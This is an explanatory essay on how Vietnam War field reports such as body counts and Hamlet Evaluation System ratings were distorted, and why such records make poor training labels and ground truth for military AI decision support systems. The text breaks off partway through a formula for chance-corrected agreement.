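# Battlefield reporting, corrupted metrics and AI decision support

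## How battle reports become numbers, and numbers become training data

A field report is a statement about events or conditions that people on the spot send up a chain of command. For example, a patrol radios in how many enemy soldiers it killed, a pilot notes that a bridge is down, or an adviser rates a village as safe. Staffs at each level add these reports together, and commanders and ministers use the resulting table of numbers to judge how a war is going. Armed forces now also feed field reports into artificial intelligence (AI) decision support systems, software that gathers and analyses information and suggests options to a commander, who decides. Errors in the reports can enter the software too.

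The American war in Vietnam is the best documented case of such numbers going wrong. From 1965 to 1973, the United States fought there on a large scale alongside the government of South Vietnam, against the regular army of North Vietnam and communist guerrillas in the South, whom Americans called the Vietcong. Moïse (2024) points out in *The War in Numbers* that nearly all the surviving statistics come from the US government. Neither South Vietnam nor the communist side published much.

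### A war without front lines

After the Normandy landings of June 1944, Allied generals could follow their progress on a map. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army measured its progress in Vietnam, lists the generals' indicators in Normandy: troops ashore, territory held, phase lines crossed, and Germans killed or captured. Vietnam had no front line. Guerrillas lived among the population and came back once American units left. Occupying ground was therefore little evidence of progress, and commanders turned to statistics as a substitute.

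People usually blame this on Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, but Moïse doubts that the military would have been much less statistical without him, since its briefings stayed that way long after he had gone. McNamara did want briefings full of numbers, which he could remember startlingly well, and he had made his name applying statistical analysis to US Army Air Forces operations in the Second World War.

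American combat units reported the results of their own fights, including the "body count" of enemy dead. South Vietnamese forces reported their own strength and losses. American advisers in the districts rated hamlets for the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), a computerised rating of government control that began in 1967. The Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon from 1962, compiled this data and sent it to the Pentagon. Its monthly "Measurement of Progress" reports included force ratios, enemy incidents, air sorties, weapons lost, the security of roads and bases, and control of population and territory. McNamara had advised that everything measurable should be measured, and MACV followed this advice. In Daddis's judgment the command measured everything "and, in a real sense, measured nothing." Few people analysed the results.

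Most of these figures were proxies, measurable things that stand in for what one wants to know. American officials wanted to know whether the South Vietnamese government was gaining on the insurgency, but they could more easily measure effort, such as the number of fortified "strategic hamlets" built or the quantity of goods handed out. Even a perfectly accurate count of hamlets built would not have shown whether the government was gaining.

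A proxy becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Moïse gives an example from 1964, when American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched for weapons each month. In response, the patrols moved to waters crowded with fishing boats, where they could search many in a short time, and away from waters where they were more likely to meet the enemy. The count became a poor measure of whether the patrols were useful, even though every reported search may have taken place.

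### Attrition, and the figures it needed

Attrition means wearing an enemy down by removing his soldiers faster than he can replace them. American forces were never allowed to invade Laos or North Vietnam with a large ground force, so they placed much of their hope in attrition. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk set goals for General William Westmoreland, MACV's commander. One was to inflict losses on the communist forces as fast as they could put men into the field.

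Enemy strength next month equals strength this month, plus new men, minus losses, so the enemy force shrinks only if it loses more men than it adds. An error in either number can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the enemy loses 5,000 men a month and adds 6,000, so its force grows by 1,000. If field reports put its losses at 7,000, headquarters will believe that the force is shrinking by 1,000 a month and that the strategy is working.

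Field units could report enemy losses, which is why Westmoreland's chief intelligence officer said that "to obtain the attrition rate, enemy bodies had to be counted." Enemy strength was harder to estimate. In January 1966 MACV put the number of enemy political personnel at 39,175, and according to Moïse that figure did not change until October 1967. He thinks that it and the companion figure for guerrillas and militia were based on so little study that they hardly deserved to be called guesses.

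Historians disagree about whether attrition was the main aim. Some hold that the Honolulu conference made it the primary objective and paid little attention to pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under government control. Daddis (2019), in *Planning for a War in Paradise*, argues that the conference set military and non-military goals together and that these goals guided the war for years. The full list of goals did include raising the share of the population living in secure areas. The count of enemy dead was therefore one indicator among many, though on either reading the command could hardly do without it.

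The casualty count was also a proxy. In Operation Attleboro, fought in Tay Ninh province in the autumn of 1966, American units reported inflicting 1,016 casualties on a Vietcong division. After the first week of November, the Vietcong mostly avoided fighting and withdrew towards Cambodia. When the Americans left, the Vietcong returned with their political hold on the province intact, which a more accurate casualty count would not have shown.

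### What an AI decision support system does

Armies have used computers to help with decisions for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, distinguish older systems, which follow fixed rules, from newer ones that use machine learning. An older system might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and the same input always gives the same output. Machine learning software extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data and adjusts its own settings in response to feedback. An engineer can check a range formula by reading it, but a learning system's rules come from the data and nobody writes them down, so errors in the data can become errors in the rules.

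*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) sketches how software could keep artillery units supplied with shells. The software would extend the Maven Smart System, the US military's best-known AI decision support system, and would work roughly as follows.

1. The software takes in the list of planned targets and estimates how much ammunition each unit will need.
2. It takes in each unit's status report, which gives the ammunition on hand, the rate of use and the expected need over the next 72 hours.
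3. It combines these with the location of stocks, the available transport and the state of the roads.
4. It drafts an ammunition order and a delivery plan.
5. An officer reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and sends it.

Other uses work the same way. The software gathers reports, images and sensor readings into one store, selects and displays what each user needs, offers options, and can write and send the orders once a human has decided. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the proposed tasks into awareness (where enemy units are), planning (which weapon to use on which target) and prediction (whether a plan will succeed). The evidence is thinner for planning than for awareness, and thinnest for prediction, because people do not follow physical laws and wars supply few examples.

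### Where field reports get in

Field reports can enter such a system as live input, the current information it works on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would have it draw on field reporting, mission reports and battle damage assessments (estimates of what a strike did to its target), among other sources, for air targeting. They also mention that the Army's supply status reports are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate. If a battery understates its stock, the software may send it shells that another battery needed more, however good the planning algorithm is.

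They can also enter earlier, as labels. A label is the answer attached to a training or test example. To teach a model to recognise a wrecked bridge, developers show it many photographs labelled "destroyed" or "intact" and adjust it until its answers match the labels. If a label comes from a pilot's mistaken report, training pushes the model towards the same mistake. That can affect recommendations long after the report has been forgotten, whereas a false report given to a model already in use may spoil only one.

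Ground truth is the record that evaluators treat as correct when they train or score a system, whether or not it is correct. Suppose crews report that 80 of 100 air strikes destroyed their targets, but only 60 did, and the other 80 reports are correct. If evaluators use the crews' reports as ground truth, a system that judges all 100 strikes correctly scores 80 per cent, while one that reproduces the crews' errors scores 100 per cent. The evaluators would rank the less accurate system higher and could not tell from the scores that they had done so.

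How easily people can catch the problem depends on the task. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, observes that if a model identifies a tank, a person can check the sensor data. A recommended plan can't be checked this way in advance, and often can't be checked afterwards either, because a plan can fail despite being the best one available, or work only by coincidence.

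### What is public and what is inference

Little is publicly known about what data fielded military systems are trained on. The US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, lists "combat-proven operational data from two decades of military and intelligence operations" as one of the country's advantages in AI. Its strategy memorandum of 9 January orders every component to hand over catalogues of its data, and anyone who refuses a request from the department's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. In *Written Statement for the Record*, the head of that office, Cameron Stanley (2026), told Congress in May of plans to train large models on classified datasets and of existing work to analyse combat footage. Neither document identifies which field reports, if any, supply the labels, or who checked them.

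Outside researchers have not supplied the missing information. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that classification limits their knowledge of current systems, and Nadibaidze and colleagues found it hard to determine even which technologies a given system contains.

The Vietnam record shows how field figures went wrong in one war. Published descriptions show that decision support systems take in field reports, and the Pentagon has said it wants to train AI on operational data. It seems reasonable to infer that a particular system's training data has faults like those in the Vietnam figures, since soldiers still write reports that their superiors read, but nobody outside the programmes can confirm this.

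### Kinds of error

Random error is one of the less harmful kinds of error because averaging reduces it. Scouts who estimate the size of an enemy column at night, for example, will by chance sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low. If their reports are independent, the random error in the average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of reports, so averaging a hundred reports cuts it to about a tenth of the random error in a single report.

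Systematic errors run in one direction or vary with who is reporting. South Vietnamese commanders listed more men on their rosters than were serving and pocketed the pay of these "ghost soldiers". Westmoreland thought ghosts might make up 10 per cent of nominal strength; John Paul Vann, an American adviser, estimated 20 per cent. Given the official total of 643,000 for the end of 1967, those estimates imply a real force of about 579,000 or 514,000. Collecting more rosters would not have helped, because the error on each ran in the same direction. Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish, two decision-support consultants writing for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, recall that ghost soldiers also inflated the Iraqi army's figures before the jihadist group ISIS took Mosul in 2014. They argue that AI could not have prevented the disaster, because the data fed into it would have been wrong.

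Rosters also show the difference between reliability, which is whether different observers agree, and validity, which is whether what they say is true. Two inspectors who read the same padded roster will report the same strength, so the figure will be reliable but wrong. The same distinction applies to the Pentagon's War Data Platform, which Stanley calls a "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence. A shared database can ensure that everyone works from the same number, but the number's accuracy depends on the data entered.

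### The evaluator's question

An evaluator has to decide whether a body of field reports is good enough to train or test a particular system for a particular use. Probasco and colleagues suggest that commanders ask how the data was generated and whether it substantiates the system's conclusions. They warn that even data about one's own side can be skewed, because some units with poor communications are missing from it and a single busy sensor can supply a disproportionate share. The evaluator can move from these general questions to a decision by working through a series of checks.

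1. Trace the figure back to whoever saw the event, if anyone did.
2. Find out whether independent observers of the same case give the same answer.
3. Look for events and places that never entered the record.
4. Work out what the reporter stood to gain or lose from the number.
5. Ask what a model would learn from reports with these faults.
6. Compare the reports with what cameras and other machines recorded, allowing for the errors of the machines.
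7. Examine how the people running the finished system measure its success.
8. Correct what is correctable, and decide which uses the data can bear.

Tracing comes first because the other checks depend on it. Agreement between two advisers about a village is useful evidence if each has been there, but it adds almost nothing if both copied the same district chief's report. The last decision can approve data for some uses and not others. Rough supply reports may be good enough to warn a planner that a battery is running low, but a poor standard for scoring the software that plans the deliveries.

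## Tracing a figure to its source, with the body count as the example

Officially, a body count was the number of enemy dead that American or allied soldiers had seen and counted after a fight. The number went through a company, a battalion, a brigade, a division, a field force (the headquarters above several divisions) and MACV before it reached the press in Saigon. To trace a figure, an evaluator follows that route backward and compares what each office received with what it sent on. The body count is a good example because several men who handled it later described what they did to it.

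### Twelve dead, from the radar to the field force

*Testimony of Michael O'Mera*, given to a group of congressmen hearing evidence about war crimes in Vietnam, describes part of the route the figures took. From April 1969 O'Mera worked as an Army captain in the operations centre of the 25th Infantry Division at Cu Chi. Brigades sent him their reports, and he posted them on the maps. He briefed the division's commanders every day and passed the numbers up to II Field Force.

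The division's bases had radars that picked up movement at night. By O'Mera's account, one brigade regularly produced figures in this way:

1. The radar shows 20 to 25 people standing still, or possibly some trees.
2. Artillery fires at the spot.
3. The brigade takes about half the number on the radar screen and reports 12 enemy dead.
4. The division accepts the 12 and sends it on.
5. Troops sweep the ground the next day and find nothing.

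Nobody in this chain saw a body. The brigade staff used a rule of thumb to turn a sensor reading into a count of 12, and after that II Field Force could not tell the figure from one that a platoon had reached by counting bodies in person.

O'Mera described a habit from memory and gave no date or grid reference. Congressman John Conyers interrupted to caution the witnesses against stating as fact what they could not prove, but he was reacting to a remark about commanders' attitudes, not to the radar figures. O'Mera also admitted that he sat at a desk and spoke to few infantrymen, so his evidence is weak on what happened in the fields. It is strong on what came into the division and what left it, because he did that work himself.

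### What could change at each step

Even when infantry had fought and there were bodies to count, someone had to decide whether the dead were enemy fighters. *The War in Numbers*, by Moïse, says that officers commonly exaggerated the count, either by inventing figures or by including civilians caught in the crossfire. Operation Speedy Express, an offensive by the 9th Infantry Division in the Mekong Delta, may be a large example. According to *A My Lai a Month*, the division claimed 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. A soldier who had taken part wrote to Westmoreland in May 1970 that the operation's atrocities amounted to "a My Lay each month for over a year", referring to the village of My Lai, where American troops had killed more than 500 civilians in 1968.

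The missing weapons don't prove that the dead were civilians, because officers may have made up some of the bodies and guerrillas may have carried off their comrades' rifles. But a unit that claims a captured rifle has to produce it, and Moïse rates the weapons figures of the early 1960s as much more reliable than the figures for enemy losses. Comparing weapons captured with enemy dead is an easy way to find operations whose body counts need a closer look.

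The radio call came next. H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American-led coalition against Iraq in 1991, had led a battalion in Vietnam during a tour in 1969 and 1970. The Deseret News' *Schwarzkopf says body counts used in Vietnam were a big lie* quotes a magazine interview in which he recalled that people would often radio him after a battle to ask for his body count. When he said he didn't know, they told him, "Well, make one up. We have to report a body count." In the longer version that Moïse quotes, Schwarzkopf adds that he would eventually say 250 to get them off his back.

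A figure like this is false before anyone writes it down. The clerk who logs 250 correctly records what the battalion commander said, so an evaluator who compares the log with the division's report will find that they match. An evaluator can't use Schwarzkopf's account to correct any particular entry, because he spoke about twenty years after the events, named no battle, and may have meant 250 only as an illustration. His account still carries some weight because he was admitting to false reports of his own.

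Units could also change a real count before sending it. According to O'Mera, a unit might call in 50 dead after artillery and air strikes, or sweep the area, count again and double the result. It might also find graves and report their number, although the men in them could have died of illness, or in an earlier fight for which another unit had already claimed them. Young combat officers quoted in Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy* said they were given quotas and ordered to go out and recount until they had enough.

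Higher headquarters could seldom correct this, and sometimes they lost information that people lower down had. O'Mera called one battalion's claim of 400 enemy dead at a base named Crook "a complete distortion", but the claim went up the chain without his opinion attached. If he had been able to mark it "doubtful", a later reader could have treated the 400 differently from an undisputed figure.

A headquarters could also get a number wrong when everyone was honest. Moïse describes an office at MACV that reported each day how many Americans had died the day before. It could count only the men whose death reports had already arrived, so the figure was often well below the real toll. President Lyndon Johnson saw these daily figures and probably did not know they were incomplete. The weekly and monthly figures for American deaths were quite accurate because late reports had time to arrive.

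In the last step, the briefing, officials in Saigon gave reporters exact tallies of enemy dead. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the body count was the measure of progress at the end of each day and each week. By then, a figure such as 10,899 could combine bodies that soldiers had examined, guesses from the air, double counts and radar echoes. Reporters could not separate these, and the figure's precision made it look as if somebody had counted every body.

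### How common the inflation was

Two officers' memories can't show how widespread these practices were. Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had become a political science professor at the University of Vermont, put the question to the generals in *The War Managers* (1977). In 1974 he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held command in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, from brigadiers in charge of a separate brigade up to the four-star commanders of MACV. He promised them anonymity and later interviewed twenty of those who replied.

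Kinnard had worked at headquarters that received these numbers. Frank Jones of the US Army War College notes in an essay on the book that Kinnard was MACV's chief of operations analysis in 1966 and 1967. From May 1969 Kinnard served at II Field Force, which received the counts from O'Mera's division. He left himself out of the survey, according to the obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013).

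Published accounts disagree about how many of the 173 generals answered. Jones gives 64 per cent, a bookseller's description of Kinnard's book gives 67 per cent, and the publisher's text for the anniversary edition of *The War Managers* gives "Nearly 70%". Sixty-four per cent, or about 111 generals, is the better figure because Jones cites page numbers in the book for his other results. The higher figures come from sales copy, and the bookseller's description wrongly dates the survey to 1947.

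Of those who answered, 61 per cent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent called the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead per American killed, a misleading way to estimate progress. The written comments were harsher. Moïse quotes one general who described the count as "A fake – totally worthless" and another who called the false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army".

About 68 of the 173 generals said that counts were often inflated, but those who did not reply might have thought differently. The share for the whole group would be 39 per cent if none of the silent generals agreed and 75 per cent if all of them did. Even 39 per cent is a lot of generals to distrust a number that their own headquarters had sent to Washington. However, the survey does not show how large the error was. A general who ticked "often inflated" could have meant a tenth too many or three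 times too many, and few generals had counted bodies themselves.

Evidence from lower ranks, gathered during the war, points the same way. The Army's chief of staff ordered the US Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970), for which 415 officers filled in a questionnaire and about 250 of them joined group discussions. Distorted reports were the most common complaint in the written answers, raised by 189 of the 415. The example they mentioned most was the efficiency report, in which a superior grades an officer. The body count was one of several other examples, so the 189 should not be read as the number of officers who distrusted it. The study team concluded that inaccurate reporting was "rampant throughout the Army". It also named aircraft readiness and absence without leave as areas where reported results were better than the real ones.

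The study team warned that its sample was not statistically representative of the officer corps, because it had drawn heavily on men selected for the Army's senior schools. The Army had rated these officers above average, so their complaints are hard to dismiss as the grumbling of men who had been passed over.

An evaluator can infer from opinions of this kind that inflation was common enough to expect in any sample of reports, but has to trace individual figures to find out which reports contain it.

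### The multiplier at headquarters

MACV altered the count once more, this time openly and by a fixed rule. For the attrition strategy it needed to know how many men the enemy had lost for good, and the dead on the battlefield were only some of them. Moïse explains the adjustment. For every 100 known enemy dead, MACV assumed that another 28 men had wounds so serious that they would die after their comrades had evacuated them, or would be disabled permanently. By 1967 it had raised the 28 to 35. In symbols, with *B* for known dead and *L* for permanent losses:

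*L* = 1.28 × *B*, and later *L* = 1.35 × *B*

An allowance of this sort is reasonable in principle, since some wounded men do die, but its effect on the records is easy to miss. Suppose units report 10,000 dead in each of two years. MACV records 12,800 losses under the first rule and 13,500 under the second, a rise of about 5 per cent with no change in the fighting. An analyst who has only the adjusted figures and doesn't know when the rule changed will mistake the rise for a small improvement in the war.

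The rule also enlarged any errors in the counts it was applied to. If MACV treated the 12 radar dead from O'Mera's division like any other report, they became about 16 permanent losses. The additional four would be men presumed to have left the field with disabling wounds, although the field was empty.

Other offices treated their own side's wounded in the opposite way. According to O'Mera, his division did not list an American as killed in action if he reached hospital alive, even if he died there five minutes later. This improved the kill ratio, which was ideally 30 to 1. He feared that these men were also left out of the national death toll, but Moïse notes that the official total for deaths by hostile action included those who died of wounds.

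MACV's figures for South Vietnamese combat deaths had the same gap for at least two years, covering only men who died promptly after being hit. When MACV found the mistake late in 1967 and added those who had died later, the total for 1966 rose by about a quarter, from 9,469 to 11,953. A ratio of MACV's adjusted enemy losses to the uncorrected South Vietnamese deaths would therefore have included men who later died of their wounds only on the enemy side.

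### Why the total may still have been about right

Moïse accepts that the body count was wildly exaggerated, but he does not think it follows that the United States greatly overestimated how many enemy soldiers it was killing. He argues that the overall figure for communist losses may have been about right anyway, because so many communist soldiers died where nobody could count them.

Moïse thinks the communist dead who went uncounted at least roughly balanced the bodies that units falsely claimed to have counted, and perhaps outnumbered them. He thinks it should have been obvious that fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died did so where their enemies could see and count the bodies. American artillery and aircraft bombarded on a huge scale, and ground troops could seldom inspect the target afterwards. Disease must also have killed a substantial number of communist soldiers. When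 infantry fought infantry, the communists often carried off their dead, or the fighting kept American and South Vietnamese troops from spreading out to search.

The United States claimed that hostile action killed 851,000 communist soldiers between 1965 and 1972. The one outside figure Moïse has to compare with this comes from Vietnam's government, which has since put its side's losses at 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing. He suspects that these are rough estimates, since both are given to the nearest hundred thousand, and says only that they are not obviously inconsistent with the American claim. The comparison is loose because the Vietnamese figures cover the whole war and the American figure covers only eight years.

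The claim that the errors cancelled out is an informed argument, not a measurement, because nobody has a list of the uncounted dead to set against the false claims. It is still strong, because the critics' evidence covers only the bodies that units said they had counted and leaves out everyone who died from bombing or malaria. Unless Moïse's point can be answered, Schwarzkopf's 250 does not prove that American estimates of enemy losses were far too high. If Moïse is right, MACV's attrition calculations erred more in their estimates of enemy strength, which were usually too low, than in their figure for enemy losses.

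### Why a correct total can't supply labels

A commander who wants to know how many men the enemy has lost since 1965 can make some use of a total in which errors cancel, but training a system on single engagements requires each entry to be right. The invented figures below show the difference.

| Event | Enemy who died | Reported body count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry fight, after which the unit doubles its count | 20 | 40 | +20 |
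| Artillery fire at a radar contact on empty ground | 0 | 12 | +12 |
| Bombing of a camp that nobody inspects | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Skirmish in which the enemy carries off two of his dead | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The total is right, but all four entries are wrong. A model trained on them would learn that shelling a radar contact kills 12 men and bombing a camp kills none, the reverse of what happened.

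The usual corrections don't help. Scaling every report down by the average rate of inflation changes nothing, because that average is zero here. Collecting more reports doesn't help either, because the errors are systematic, like those on the padded South Vietnamese rosters.

Body counts are also unreliable for comparing units, because some commanders cared more about the number than others. A ranking by body count would tend to put the honest units near the bottom. In *The Generals*, Thomas Ricks quotes General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division before O'Mera's time there. Weyand said that he did not know his division's body count "and I didn't care a hell of a lot". His battalions therefore had less reason to invent numbers than a battalion whose commander wanted a large figure every night, though this doesn't prove that they counted honestly.

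Even trends in the body count are unsafe to rely on. According to Moïse, American bombers and fighter-bombers used 793,663 tons of munitions on South Vietnam in 1968 and 113,395 tons in 1971. If uncounted deaths rose and fell with the bombing, while false claims depended on how hard headquarters pressed the infantry, the two could cancel out over eight years without cancelling out in any single year. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a developer who uses the yearly figures is assuming that it did not.

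### What to ask of any figure

The first step is to establish who saw the event and exactly what they saw. Daddis describes a day in Operation Attleboro, 6 November 1966, when artillery and B-52 bombers pounded suspected enemy positions and the Americans put enemy casualties at 170. An evaluator would want to know how many of those casualties soldiers saw and how many somebody estimated from the weight of the bombardment. If the record doesn't show which are which, all 170 count as estimates for training or testing.

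Schwarzkopf seems to have drawn a similar lesson. As commander in the war against Iraq, he banned body counts, and Stars and Stripes (1991) reported that his officers would measure the battle by wrecked tanks, guns and helicopters. At a briefing reprinted in the U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in the Persian Gulf, 1990-1991*, he doubted that there had ever been "a successful count of the dead", partly because armies have to bury them. A wrecked tank usually stays put long enough for a second person to count it, although two units can still claim the same one.

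The evaluator then needs to know who altered the figure, and by what rule. Doubling a count is fraud and adding 35 per cent for the wounded is an estimate, but both leave a number in the database that no observer reported. A usable record includes the original number, each later version, and the name of the office that made each change. It also includes the definitions, such as whether "killed" covers men who died in hospital.

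Tracing a figure to its source depends on whether the raw report survives. The official figure for Americans killed by hostile action in 1973 is 237. The government was slow to declare a man dead without his body, and it often recorded the date of the declaration as the date of death. Because a record exists for each man, Moïse could check the casualty files, and he found that only 19 of the deaths occurred in 1973. No such records exist for the bodies in Schwarzkopf's figure of 250.

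A computer file from the time is not necessarily a raw report. One widely cited study used the US military's wartime databases to calculate that American aircraft had dropped 2,756,941 tons of bombs on Cambodia. Moïse points out that the databases contained B-52 missions with loads of fifty tons or more per aircraft, which no B-52 could carry, and the study's authors later disavowed the total. A reconstruction under Air Force general Raymond Furlong gives 539,129 tons. Furlong's team had to work around records of the secret bombing of Cambodia that officers had falsified, so even an original document may need checking against a source its author did not control. Where only a headquarters total survives, an evaluator can use it as evidence of what that headquarters believed, but should not use it to label individual fights.

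## Testing whether raters agree, with the hamlet ratings as the example

A hamlet's grade of "B" was the judgement of an American officer who had visited the place or asked about it. It can't be checked directly the way a body count can, at least in principle, by looking for the bodies. An evaluator can test the judgement by asking other people who know the hamlet to rate it too, without telling them the officer's grade, and seeing how closely the ratings match. In 1967 the US Army paid for such a test of the Hamlet Evaluation System. The summary of the results was more reassuring than the tables.

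### How a worksheet became a grade

A hamlet was a subdivision of a village, and the average South Vietnamese village had five. From May 1964 American and South Vietnamese officials reported jointly on the countryside, mostly on its military security. McNamara asked for something better, and the HES began in January 1967. NARA's *List of Scanned Documentation*, the US National Archives' guide to the surviving computer files, describes the system, which worked like this:

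1. Each month the American adviser in a district fills in a worksheet for every hamlet that the government controls at least partly.
2. For each of 18 indicators he picks one of five descriptions, from A (best) to E (worst).
3. He notes how confident he is in his answers.
4. Advisers at province headquarters review the worksheets and send them to Saigon.
5. A computer turns each letter into a number, from 5 for A to 1 for E, and averages the 18 numbers.

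Nine indicators covered security (the guerrillas' military and political activity, and the hamlet's defences). The other nine covered development (local administration, health, schooling, welfare and the economy). For schooling, a hamlet earned a B if at least 90 per cent of its children were enrolled in primary school, and a C if formal schooling existed but at least a quarter of the children were not enrolled.

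| Grade | Average score | Official meaning, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.50–5.00 | Adequate defence forces, guerrillas' political network gone, public works under way |
| B | 3.50–4.49 | Some threat, but defence organised and partly effective |
| C | 2.50–3.49 | Infrequent guerrilla harassment, residents active in local government |
| D | 1.50–2.49 | Guerrillas weakened but still a threat inside the hamlet |
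| E | 1.00–1.49 | Guerrillas effective, some government control visible |
| VC | Not scored | Under Vietcong control |

An example in MACV's instructions shows how an overall average can hide a large difference between security and development. A hamlet gets three As, four Bs and two Cs for security, which add up to 37 points, and two Cs, four Ds and three Es for development, which add up to 17. The total of 54 points, divided by 18 ratings, gives an average of 3.0, which is a C. But the hamlet averages 4.1 on security, a B, and 1.9 on development, a D.

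MACV counted A, B and C hamlets as "relatively secure". According to the totals in *The War in Numbers*, 4,700 of 11,830 hamlets (40 per cent) had those grades in January 1967, and 9,174 of 11,340 (81 per cent) had them in January 1970. Some hamlets were missing from the ratings. Pentagon analysts used the data in reports to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the secretary of defense and the president.

### The field test

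By June 1967 MACV thought the system was settled enough to test. It wanted somebody other than the staff who ran the ratings to run the test, so an Army evaluation unit hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Fieldwork began that August, and the results appeared in May 1968 as Pool, Fowler and colleagues' *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*.

American teams of a Special Forces officer and a civilian analyst visited 40 districts, about 18 per cent of those with advisers. They usually stayed overnight and questioned the district adviser and his staff, promising anonymity. In 28 of these districts, students from Saigon University interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The students and the American teams kept apart in the field so that residents would not connect them.

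The students did not ask anyone to grade a hamlet from A to E. They asked villagers whether it was safe to go to the market in the evening, where they went when they were ill, and whether they sent their children to school. The study's analysts then read each interview and graded the answers by the official HES criteria. They produced three ratings to set beside the adviser's:

- The villagers' rating averaged the grades from all the villagers interviewed in a hamlet. If two interviews pointed to a D, one to a C and two to a B, the hamlet got a C on that indicator.
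- The hamlet chief's rating came from his interview alone.
- The analysts' rating was their own judgement, which had to fall somewhere between the lowest and highest grades in the other two.

The three ratings were not independent, because the same analysts made all of them from the same interviews. The analysts may also have known the grades they were checking, since the American teams reviewed the current HES ratings before entering an area and the form for hamlet chiefs had a space for the HES score at the top. Pool and colleagues describe no step to hide the grades from whoever read the interviews. An evaluator running such a test today would hide them, because a rater who has seen a B will more readily give a B.

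The sample also left out hamlets rated E or VC, the two worst categories, because they were too dangerous for the students to enter and conduct interviews. Of the 106 hamlets sampled, the HES rated about 1 per cent A, 43 per cent B, 40 per cent C and 17 per cent D. The test therefore gives no evidence about the ratings of E and VC hamlets, which made up 4,276 of the country's 11,846 hamlets, or 36 per cent, in January 1968.

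Pool and colleagues wrote that they were measuring reliability, and that "validity is impossible to prove" without some absolute standard for how pacified a hamlet was.

### How far the ratings matched

The study's main measure was the correlation coefficient, *r*. It is 1 if two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for.

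| Compared with the HES | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | .07 | – | – |
| Hamlet chiefs | .35 | .53 | .30 |
| Analysts | .23 | .53 | .14 |

The villagers did not know enough about security for a separate comparison. On the overall grade, their answers accounted for about half of 1 per cent of the variation in the advisers' ratings (.07² = .005), and the analysts' ratings accounted for 5 per cent. Agreement on security was much higher. The chiefs' and analysts' ratings each accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in the advisers' ratings, which is respectable for two people judging something as vague as safety but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

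Agreement varied widely from one indicator to another. Advisers and analysts agreed best on military incidents (.54) and fairly well on the share of refugees (.43) and education (.39). Pool and colleagues suggest that education did well because it is easy to quantify, since an adviser can count heads and classrooms. Agreement was lowest on misconduct by friendly troops, where the advisers' answers correlated at −.06 with the villagers', −.07 with the chiefs' and −.02 with the analysts', so an adviser's entry did not indicate what the people living there reported.

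Some of the disagreement came from the form. Of the 40 advisers, 28 had trouble translating what they saw into the HES factors. The worksheet's item on medical care mentioned only visits by medical teams, so some advisers who used only the worksheet gave an E to hamlets that had a good government clinic a short ride away. The full guidelines allowed a higher grade, so two advisers who agreed about the clinic could still grade the hamlet differently.

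The advisers' ratings matched the hamlet chiefs' best overall, but that match is also the most suspect. Thirty of the 40 advisers named the district chief as a source for their ratings, and 18 named village or hamlet chiefs. In 70 per cent of the districts, advisers said their only sources besides their own observation were Vietnamese. If a hamlet chief told the adviser in July that the guerrillas had gone, and told a student the same thing in September, the two ratings would match whether or not it was true. The match may be closer because the chiefs knew their hamlets better than the villagers did, but a shared source could also produce the correlation.

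Pool and colleagues had a reasonable defence of the low figures. Every comparison rating contains random error of its own, so two raters will match each other less well than either matches the truth. There is a standard formula for this. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of two ratings, from 0 to 1, then

observed *r* = underlying *r* × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂)

Two ratings with a reliability of .5 would correlate at only .5 even if both measured exactly the same thing. For unreliability alone to reduce a perfect correlation to .07, both ratings would need a reliability of about .07, which is almost pure noise. The sample also lowers the correlation somewhat, because 82 per cent of the hamlets were rated B or C and correlations shrink when cases are much alike. Even so, the villagers' answers and the advisers' grades are unlikely to both be good measures of the same thing.

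The defence also depends on the raters' errors being independent. If an adviser and a chief make the same mistake, their ratings will agree more closely with each other than with the truth.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The study also used a more lenient measure, which counted how often two ratings fell within one letter grade of each other. Advisers' and villagers' ratings were that close in 68.9 per cent of the hamlets. That sounds like decent agreement, and Pool and colleagues relied on results like this when they called the HES "basically sound" as a reporting device nationally and down to the district level.

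Two raters can agree often even when their ratings contain no information about the hamlets. Suppose two clerks who have never left Saigon each stamp "secure" on 90 per cent of hamlet files at random. Both will stamp 81 per cent of the files (.9 × .9) and both will leave 1 per cent unstamped (.1 × .1), so they will agree on 82 per cent of the hamlets.

Pool and colleagues calculated how much agreement chance alone would produce in their own data. They took the share of hamlets that advisers put at each level, did the same for the villagers' ratings, and multiplied the shares together to get the agreement that would occur "even if the facts in any particular village had no impact". The result was 66.8 per cent, or about 71 matches in a sample of 106. The advisers and villagers agreed on 73.

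The usual way to express this is to ask how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved. With *p*ₒ for observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance:

chance-corrected agreement = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

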